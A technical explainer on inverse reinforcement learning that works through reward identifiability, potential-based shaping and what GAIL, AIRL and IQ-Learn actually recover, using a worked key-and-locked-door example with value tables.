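# Instrumental value in rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning

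## Recovering a reward from behaviour, and an example with a key and a door

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. These methods produce a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a number for how good that step is in itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function first, and an algorithm then finds, by trial and error, behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

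People want such methods for tasks whose reward nobody knows how to write. A chess reward is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rewards for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg are harder to write, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and older, related work in econometrics. People can show a robot how to do these tasks far more easily than they can score its performance.

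But people do most things for the sake of something else. A driver fills the tank to get home, yet a reward recovered from that driver's trips may well assign value to buying petrol, as if the driver enjoyed it. The mistake is hard to spot because such a reward can reproduce the observed trips perfectly. If the driver switches to an electric car, though, the reward still favours a stop at the petrol station.

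### States, actions and values

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward r(s, a) scores each step. Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone and others let it depend on the next state as well, a choice that matters a good deal later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now.

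A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value V*(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy will collect from state s onward, on average if the dynamics involve chance. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for someone who takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards. Two lines tie them together:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summing over next states s′

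V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation, which defines V* in terms of itself. Rawat and Rust give the standard argument that the equation still has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at V* shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating this makes every starting guess converge to the same solution, which also gives a way to compute it.

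The advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

The first of the two lines splits the value of an action into its immediate reward, r(s, a), and its instrumental value, which comes only from where the action leads. Someone choosing well cares about the sum, so an observer who watches the choices gets evidence about the sum. The observer then has to work out the split, and most of the problems with recovered rewards start at this step.

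### Two models of the expert

An IRL method takes as given the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, along with demonstrations from an expert, the person or agent being observed. It searches for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Whether a reward explains them depends on how good we assume the expert is.

In Ng and Russell's model, the expert always takes a best action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition this places on a reward that depends only on the current state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in the next states they lead to. A reward meets the condition if, in every state, the expert's action leads to next states whose average value, under the expert's policy, is at least as high as any other action would reach.

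Very many rewards make the expert's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every action equally good and therefore every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. As a heuristic remedy, they preferred a reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

A second problem with the model is that real experts make mistakes. An optimal policy generally has one best action in each state and takes it every time, but recorded choices vary. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians deal with this by assuming the decision maker sees things the observer does not, so fully determined choices look random to the observer. Machine learning researchers mostly built the randomness into their models of the expert instead.

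Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this for whole paths in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the dynamics involve no chance, their model gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with slightly less reward is slightly less likely. The formula follows from the maximum entropy principle, which is to choose the most random distribution that matches the demonstrations on a list of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the driver's route, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

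Chance in the dynamics spoils the path formula. A reckless route with a small hope of a very large reward can come out as a likely choice, because the formula credits the driver with the luck. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an expert modelled in this way would be risk-seeking. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already supplied the repair, which is to randomise over actions one at a time, using only what the expert knows at that moment. In Gleave and Toyer's notation, with discounting, the model is:

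Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp Q_soft(s, a), summing over actions a

probability of a in s = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

This is the soft-optimal expert. Its Bellman equation differs from the standard one only in replacing the maximum with a logarithm of summed exponentials, a "soft" maximum. The expert acts as if it receives a bonus, on top of the reward, for keeping its choices varied. Better actions are more likely, but every action has nonzero probability, so no demonstration is impossible under the model.

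The 2010 paper tested that tolerance on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy demonstrations of hovering. A rival method did poorly because it searched for a cost function that would make the demonstrations optimal, and none existed. The soft model produced a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost.

A soft-optimal expert also reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, whose choices show only which action is best. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are, so the frequencies show how much worse each action is. In particular, a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the behaviour, unless the expert chooses at random.

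### Means, ends and changed circumstances

The terms reward and value make the old distinction between ends and means exact. An end has reward of its own, while a means has high value but zero or even negative reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which a state has a reward of −1 but a high value, because an agent must pass through it to reach a large reward.

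Their everyday case is Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about health. An assistant that gets this wrong will either cook more of something Alice hates or waste time looking for healthier ice cream. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the same point with Miriam, who gets vaccinated. If the observer's model attaches a positive reward to being vaccinated but leaves out the link between vaccination and not catching flu, the observer can't use it to infer that Miriam wants to avoid flu.

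Recovering a reward is useful because the world changes. In an unchanging world, the assistant could simply copy the behaviour. Behaviour cloning does this by training a model directly on pairs of states and actions, with no need for a reward, so IRL would be a roundabout way to get the same result. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual argument that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward can, in principle, transfer to dynamics nobody has demonstrated in. Given new dynamics, one solves the Bellman equation again with the old reward.

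The taxi study already relied on this. Each trip had its own destination and so was a slightly different decision problem, but the study used one set of road preferences for every trip. Economists apply the same idea to bigger changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation in the rate, so past behaviour gives no direct evidence of what drivers would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how owners would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut emissions.

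All of this assumes that the recovered numbers describe what people want. If an estimated preference for cars was really a response to the old tax, it would give the wrong forecast for the new tax, however well it fitted the old data.

### The key and the door

A world with four states is enough to show the problem with numbers. In S the agent is outside a locked treasure room without a key. In K it is outside with the key. In T it is inside the room, and End is the state after that. Every state has the same two actions, "reach for key" and "try door", and transitions are deterministic.

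In S, reaching for the key leads to K, and trying the door leaves the agent in S because the door is locked. In K, reaching for the key again changes nothing, and trying the door leads to T. Both actions lead from T to End, and End leads only to itself. The true reward is 10 in T and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9.

We can solve the Bellman equation by starting with a value of zero for every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The first pass gives T its reward of 10 and leaves the rest at zero. The second gives K a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the door leads to T. The third gives S a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and after that the values stop changing. Each pass spreads value one step further back from the treasure, so K and S have value even though they earn no reward themselves.

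In S, reaching for the key leads to K, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Trying the locked door leaves the agent in S, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. In K, trying the door has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and reaching for the key again has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Subtracting each state's V* from its Q-values gives the advantages.

| State | Reward | V* | Q* reach | Q* door | A* reach | A* door |
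|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (outside, no key) | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 | −0.81 |
| K (outside, key in hand) | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| T (treasure room) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holding the key has a value of 9 and a reward of 0, so it is valuable only as a means. The treasure room has a value of 10, all of which is reward.

An expert who always takes the best action reaches for the key in S and tries the door in K, whether the treasure is worth 1 or 1,000. A soft-optimal expert takes these actions with probabilities of about 0.76 in S and 0.79 in K, found by solving the soft equations for this world. If the treasure were worth 100, both probabilities would rise above 0.999.

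Now suppose someone leaves the door unlocked, so that trying it from S leads straight to T. A cloned policy still fetches the key first and collects 8.1, while an agent that replans with the true reward goes straight through the door and collects 9.

Suppose instead that the recovered reward is correct for the treasure but also adds some amount x for every step that starts with the key in hand. Using the key is then worth x + 9, and standing outside holding it forever is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x. If x is greater than 1, the agent never opens the door. Something similar happened in the arcade game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because it was rewarded for being partway to the key.

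A reward that large would at least show up in the original world, since the expert does open the door, but smaller ones might not. For an expert who always takes the best action, Oh's condition requires here that K be worth at least as much as S, and T at least as much as K. With the reward for T fixed at 10 and the other rewards at 0, any x between −9 and 1 satisfies both requirements. So even with unlimited perfect demonstrations, we can't distinguish an expert who likes holding the key from one who strongly dislikes it.

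The soft-optimal expert narrows this down. At x = 0.5 the probability of trying the door in K would fall from 0.79 to about 0.67, and enough demonstrations would show the difference. But potential-based shaping can add a reward for getting the key while leaving even these probabilities unchanged. We also need to explain why many algorithms do return a reward for getting the key when the expert wanted only the treasure and used the key just to get through the door.

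## What demonstrations cannot settle: potential-based shaping

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning. When a task gives its reward only at the end, an agent needs many trials to learn which early steps helped, so programmers add small rewards for progress. Early attempts often changed what the agent finally learned to do. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains that if an agent earned extra reward in one area and lost nothing by leaving, it could collect more reward by returning repeatedly.

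Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Choose a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by entering a state with high potential and loses it by leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ. This helps a programmer who wants to give an agent hints, but it is a serious problem for an observer trying to recover the reward, because every choice of Φ yields another reward that fits the same behaviour, and many of these assign value to states that are only means to an end.

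### Why shaping leaves behaviour unchanged

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. For a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. So shaping lowers the return of every path that starts in s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀).

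Since this holds for every path, it also holds for averages over paths, and therefore for values:

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

shaped V*(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The state's value V also falls by Φ(s), so the advantage, Q minus V, doesn't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) proves that soft Q-values fall by Φ(s) too. A soft-optimal expert's choice probabilities depend only on differences between soft Q-values in the same state, so they don't change either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so even the ranking of bad policies stays the same.

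When an episode ends after N steps, shaping leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent stops. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes the leftover term.

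*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a more intuitive explanation of why shaping is harmless. It proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with Φ as its first guess at the Q-values. The guess affects how long learning takes, but experience corrects its errors. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against extending this equivalence to every learning rule, but the theorem about optimal policies doesn't depend on the equivalence.

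### The key and the door with shaped rewards

In the example of the key and the locked door, the true reward is 10 in the treasure room and 0 everywhere else. Suppose we give the states S, K, T and End the potentials 0, 5, 5 and 0. Picking up the key now earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Every step that starts in K, whether the agent waits there or goes through the door, earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The treasure room earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. The table compares this reward with the true one and with two other shaped rewards.

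| Step | True reward | Φ = 0, 5, 5, 0 | Φ = 0, 20, 20, 0 | Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to K (pick up key) | 0 | 4.5 | 18 | 0 |
| S to S (try locked door) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| K to T (open door) | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| K to K (wait with key) | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.9 |
| T to End (treasure) | 10 | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| End to End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best return from S | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

With the first shaped reward, the best path from S earns 4.5, then −0.5, then 5. The discounted total is 4.5 − 0.45 + 4.05 = 8.1, the same as before. Someone reading this reward would conclude that the agent likes getting the key almost as much as getting the treasure. The small penalty for each step that starts in K keeps the agent from stopping once it has the key.

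The potentials can be as large as we like. With 20 in place of 5, the reward is 18 for picking up the key and −10 for entering the treasure room, which makes the agent seem to love keys and hate treasure. The return from S is still 18 − 1.8 − 8.1 = 8.1. The agent still goes through the door, because staying in K forever would give −2 at every step, for a discounted return of −20, while leaving gives −2 − 0.9 × 10 = −11. A soft-optimal expert would also choose actions with the same probabilities under both shaped rewards as under the true one.

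The last column uses V* itself as the potential. The shaped reward is r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the advantage. (If transitions are random, this holds on average over next states.) The value of every state becomes V*(s) − V*(s) = 0. All instrumental value has moved into the reward, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally by avoiding negative rewards. Reaching the treasure earns 0, the same as picking up the key or opening the door. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls the advantage a valid but heavily "entangled" reward, since the reward for each action depends on what the best policy would do in the original environment.

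### What "only" means in the converse

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Fu and colleagues put it, potential-based shaping is the only class of reward transformations that preserves the optimal policy "without prior knowledge of the dynamics". *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, reproduces the formal statement that if an extra reward doesn't have the potential form, then for some dynamics and some original reward, no optimal policy of the altered problem is optimal in the original one. Such a reward may still preserve an optimal policy in a particular environment.

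An example is a bonus x for every step that starts with the key in hand, which no potential can produce. With x = 0.5, the wait in K would require Φ(K) = −5, and the wait in S would require Φ(S) = 0. Picking up the key would then have to earn −4.5, but this bonus leaves it at 0. Still, when the treasure is worth 10, any x between −9 and 1 keeps the expert's behaviour optimal. Shaping would keep it optimal even if the treasure were worth only 4, but a bonus of 0.5 would not, because holding the key forever would be worth 5 and opening the door would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1.

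Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* allows for this when it states the converse. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers people who know only which transitions are possible. On transition graphs with a property it calls "distinguishing actions", shaping is still the only extra reward that is sure to be safe.

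The converse is less useful here than it seems, because IRL usually takes place in one environment with known dynamics. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, write that any reward equivalent to a given one is a shaped version of it. The key bonus is a counterexample when the dynamics are fixed and "equivalent" means having the same optimal policies. How many rewards fit the demonstrations depends on the model of the expert.

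### One free number per state for a soft-optimal expert

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the exact answer for a soft-optimal expert. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the expert's policy π perfectly. Choose any function V that gives each state a number. Then the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

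makes π exactly the soft-optimal policy, with V as its soft value function. Every reward that fits has this form. (In the original, the logarithm carries a factor for how random the expert is, which is 1 here.)

We can check this by substituting the reward into the soft equation for Q. The next-state terms cancel, leaving Q_soft(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in π sum to 1, the exponentials of these Q-values sum to exp V(s). The soft value of s is the log of that sum, which is V(s), as claimed. The model then predicts action a with probability exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V(s)), which equals π(a | s).

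The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a | s). In the key example this gives:

| State | Reward for "reach for key" | Reward for "try door" |
|---|---|---|
| S | −0.28 | −1.42 |
| K | −1.55 | −0.24 |
| T | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| End | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The treasure room gets the same reward as End, since the expert picks actions at random in both. The rewards in S and K depend only on how often the expert takes each action. Yet this reward predicts the expert's choices perfectly. To recover the true reward, we would have to set V to the true soft values, which are about 14.2, 15.5, 16.9 and 6.9 for the four states. We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether to use those values or four zeros.

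The policy cannot fully determine the reward because it contains fewer independent numbers. With four states and two actions, the reward consists of eight numbers. The policy supplies only one independent number per state, because the two action probabilities must sum to 1, so four unknowns remain, one for each state. In general, with n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknowns and the policy supplies n × (k − 1) numbers, so n remain free. The policy shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how good it is to be in that state.

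More demonstrations from the same environment can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each action in a state and of each transition. A growing record only brings the observed frequencies closer to these probabilities, provided that every state and action keeps coming up.

If rewards depend only on the state and action, any two that fit a soft-optimal expert differ only by a shaping term, whose potential is the difference between the two choices of V. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step is harmless, and is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Cao and colleagues show that observing the expert with different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to such a constant.

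Cao and colleagues credit a similar result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002 for a different model of why people's choices vary. The ambiguity also remains in tasks of fixed length if the reward can change from one step to the next.

### What an expert who never errs leaves open

An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe every fitting reward for tasks of fixed length, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives the discounted version. With c(s, a) for the penalty on an action, it is:

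r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − c(s, a)

Here V is again any function of the state. The penalty c(s, a) equals minus the advantage. It is zero for actions a perfect expert takes and can be any non-negative number for actions the expert never takes. Metelli and colleagues note that the probabilities in such an expert's policy show only which actions the expert takes, since every action with a nonzero probability must be optimal.

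Suppose the reward is 1 for picking up the key and 0 for everything else, including the treasure. In S, reaching for the key is worth 1, and trying the locked door first is worth 0.9 because it delays the key by one step. In K, no reward remains, so opening the door and waiting are both worth 0. The expert's behaviour is therefore optimal in both states, and no number of perfect demonstrations can rule this reward out. But an agent trained on it has no reason to open the door, and may wait outside with the key forever.

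Like the all-zero reward, this one fits only because of ties. Another degenerate solution gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action, which just rewrites the policy as a reward. This can fail if the reward for the expert's action varies from state to state, although Cao and colleagues suggest in passing that any positive values would work. If the expert's action had a reward of 1 in one state and 100 in another, it could be better to take an action with no reward in the first state to reach the second.

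We can rule out ties by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption for most of their results on optimal experts. An action that the expert never takes must then be strictly worse than the best one, which excludes both the zero reward and the reward for the key alone. But the assumption doesn't help much in the key example. A reward of 1 for picking up the key and 0.001 for the treasure makes opening the door strictly better than waiting, by 0.00009. This reward fits a perfect expert with no tie in S or K, even though it makes the treasure a thousand times less important than the key. A soft-optimal expert would open the door in K only about half the time with this reward, compared with 79% of the time with the true reward, so an observer of a soft-optimal expert could reject this reward.

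Recorded paths constrain the reward even less than a full policy does. A perfect expert may never enter some parts of the environment, and Skalse and colleagues show that rewards there are almost unconstrained. The main limit is that these rewards must not make entering those parts better than what the expert does.

Some researchers have responded by estimating the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, known as the feasible set, instead of choosing one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as "the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing". Metelli and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to estimate this set must grow with at least the cube of the task's length and the inverse square of the permitted error. More samples make the estimate more accurate, but they don't shrink the set itself.

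*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from the same kind of set, but requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. These constraints remove differences of scale and exclude the zero reward, but they still allow a reward that is equal for every state and action, which is just as uninformative.

### Which data settle what, and for which uses

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how we plan to use the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat both data sources and uses as functions of a reward. If two rewards produce the same data, we can't distinguish them with any amount of that data. If they also produce the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one we recover. A use tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if this is true of every pair of rewards that produce the same data.

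Skalse and colleagues' classification includes two kinds of change besides shaping. The first, which they call S′-redistribution, applies when the dynamics involve chance. It changes the rewards for the possible next states but preserves their average, so it requires a reward that depends on the next state. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for both. The second kind changes the rewards for transitions that never occur, either because they are impossible or because the agent can't reach them from a starting state.

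The table lists what each source leaves undetermined even with unlimited data. The last column covers the key example, where every run starts in S.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal | Can a reward for getting the key stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Q-values | S′-redistribution | No |
| Paths of a soft-optimal expert | Shaping, S′-redistribution, unreachable transitions | Yes |
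| Paths of an expert who takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same best actions in visited states | Yes |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with zero potential in starting states, unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Impossible transitions | No |

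Even exact scores for complete runs can't distinguish the first shaped reward in the key example from the true reward. Its potential in S is zero, so every run from S has the same total under both. To tell them apart, someone has to score part of a run, such as the single step of picking up the key. The comparisons in the last two rows assume a rater whose mistakes follow a specific formula and become less likely as the difference in return grows.

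Planning in the original environment requires the least of the reward. Any reward with the same best actions will do, so all the sources in the table are good enough. Noiseless comparisons may not be enough, because they give only the order of the returns, and in stochastic environments an agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

Other uses require more of the recovered reward. Shaping doesn't affect predictions of how often a soft-optimal expert will take each action, but these predictions also require the right gaps in value between actions, which a perfect expert doesn't reveal. Shaping does affect estimates of the expert's expected return from each state, because it changes every value by Φ(s). Reading the reward to learn what the expert wants for its own sake requires exactly the right reward, at least for steps that can actually happen. Planning in a different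 environment can fail even with a reward that was perfect for planning in the original one.

These results describe what is possible in principle, but a learning algorithm may still struggle with a reward that has the right optimal policy. Cooke and colleagues compared three such rewards in a five-by-five grid: the original, a shaped version and one recovered by maximum entropy IRL. They trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on each reward with 500 random seeds and 50,000 steps per run. They set the shaped reward's potential halfway between the optimal value and the highest Q-value of a policy that acts at random. DQN learned fastest with the shaped reward, but with the recovered reward it got stuck in one state and failed to reach the goal.

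Combining two sources can narrow down the reward further than using either alone if each reveals changes to the reward that the other misses. For example, exact Q-values reveal shaping but not S′-redistribution, while exact returns reveal S′-redistribution but miss some shaping. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

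## What each algorithm returns: a reward, a Q-value or an advantage

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, but an algorithm returns only one function. Papers and code usually call that function the reward, although it may be a Q-value or an advantage. Mixing these up can make an agent trained on the function fail at its task. In the example of the key and the locked door, an agent trained on the expert's Q-values as if they were rewards picks up the key and then stands outside the door forever.

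### Adversarial methods

An adversarial method trains a policy, called the learner, against a classifier, called the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner keeps changing its behaviour to make it harder to distinguish from the expert's.

Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Its discriminator can be any function of the state and action. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, their data are indistinguishable, so the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every state and action. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so waiting outside the door is as good as taking the treasure. If the agent can end the task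 early, though, a positive constant favours prolonging the task and a negative one favours finishing quickly.

Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the discriminator from a learned function f(s, a) and the learner's own action probabilities:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

At the optimum the learner matches the expert and D is again 0.5 everywhere. But D can only equal 0.5 if exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), so f must equal log π(a | s). A soft-optimal expert chooses actions with probability exp(Q_soft − V_soft), which gives:

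f*(s, a) = log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)

This is the soft advantage, the counterpart of A* for a soft-optimal expert. It is the true reward shaped with V_soft as the potential. It is negative even for the best action, because a soft-optimal expert gives every action a probability below 1.

AIRL's training signal is easy to mistake for the reward. The learner trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, where −log π is a bonus for keeping choices varied. At the optimum, f equals log π, so anyone who saves the training signal instead of f gets a reward that is zero everywhere.

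An earlier design by Finn and colleagues applied the same formula to whole paths. At its optimum, f gives the total reward of a path up to a constant, so the total doesn't have to be divided among the steps. But using whole paths made training unstable. On a benchmark with a simulated four-legged "ant", Fu and colleagues got a score of 461 with the whole-path version and 1,239 with AIRL, compared with 1,538 for the expert. AIRL's use of single steps made the method practical, but it also made the output an advantage.

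They confirmed this in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in one particular state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward could depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped advantage. After a change of dynamics, a policy trained on it did only slightly better than acting at random. (AIRL's full version splits f into a reward and a shaping term to avoid this.)

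The key example shows why an advantage transfers badly. A* assigns −0.81 to trying the door in S because the door was locked when the expert was there. If someone leaves the door unlocked, A* still assigns −0.81 to trying it, so an agent trained on A* fetches the key first and collects 8.1 instead of 9, as a cloned policy would.

### Methods that learn a soft Q-function

Adversarial training is often unstable, and Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid it by learning a single function, Q(s, a). The policy and the soft value V(s) follow directly from Q. The reward takes one more step, which they call the inverse soft Bellman operator:

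r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state from a soft Q-value leaves the reward for the step itself. In the key example, the true soft Q-values are 15.24 for opening the door and 16.24 for being in the treasure room, which makes the two look almost equally good. The soft value of the treasure room is 16.93 and that of End is 6.93. Subtracting 0.9 × 16.93 from the first Q-value and 0.9 × 6.93 from the second gives the correct rewards, 0 and 10.

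Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function and vice versa. Demonstrations leave one number per state free in Q, so they don't determine the reward either. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that adding a constant to every Q-value in a state raises the state's soft value by the same amount, so Q − V stays the same.

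Suppose the learned Q-values in K are both 5 too low. The policy is still exactly right, but the inverse step returns a reward of 4.5 for picking up the key, −0.5 for waiting with it and −5 for opening the door. We need the inverse step to turn a Q-function into a reward, but it can't remove a reward for getting the key that arises because the Q-values in a state are all off by the same constant.

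IQ-Learn chooses the constants by penalising large rewards. With a penalty on the squared reward, its objective simplifies to:

average of log π(a | s) − α × average of r(s, a)²

Both averages are over the expert's visits, discounted by γ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term measures how well the policy predicts the demonstrations. It is the same for the true reward and log π, since both predict the same choices. The second term differs between them. In the key example, the average squared reward is about 7.6 for the true reward and 0.5 for log π. So log π, under which the treasure room earns no more than End, is penalised less than the true reward. A single large reward at the end of a task incurs a large penalty, and spreading it over earlier steps reduces the penalty.

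Garg and colleagues report that their learned rewards correlate strongly with the true ones on standard benchmarks, and they take this as support for using the method to recover rewards. But a shaped reward can also correlate strongly with the true one, especially if the test compares totals over complete runs from the same starting state.

Another option is to make the choice of constants explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from log π, which already solves the maximum entropy problem and is enough to compare any two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor. Other uses, such as planning with new dynamics, require an additional fact about the reward in every state, for example that a "do nothing" action earns zero. The paper proves that such a fact determines the reward completely.

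The supplied fact has to be true, though. Suppose we say that reaching for the key earns 0 in every state. This is right in S, K and End, but in the treasure room both actions earn 10. Solving for the reward then gives 9 for opening the door and 0 for everything else, including the treasure. The treasure's reward, discounted by one step, is now assigned to opening the door, which is a means of getting the treasure. This reward still predicts the expert's choices perfectly.

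### Using each function as the reward

Suppose an agent is trained in the original environment with each of these functions as the reward and γ = 0.9, and that it always takes the best action. The table shows the agent's two options once it holds the key, and the true reward it collects from S as a result.

| Function used as the reward | Return from waiting with the key forever | Return from opening the door | True return from S |
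|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| A* | −9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| log π of the soft-optimal expert | −15.5 | −6.5 | 8.1 |
| Q* | 81 | 18 | 0 |
| V* of the current state | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| GAIL's discriminator (0.5) | 5 | 5 | Anything from 0 to 8.1 |

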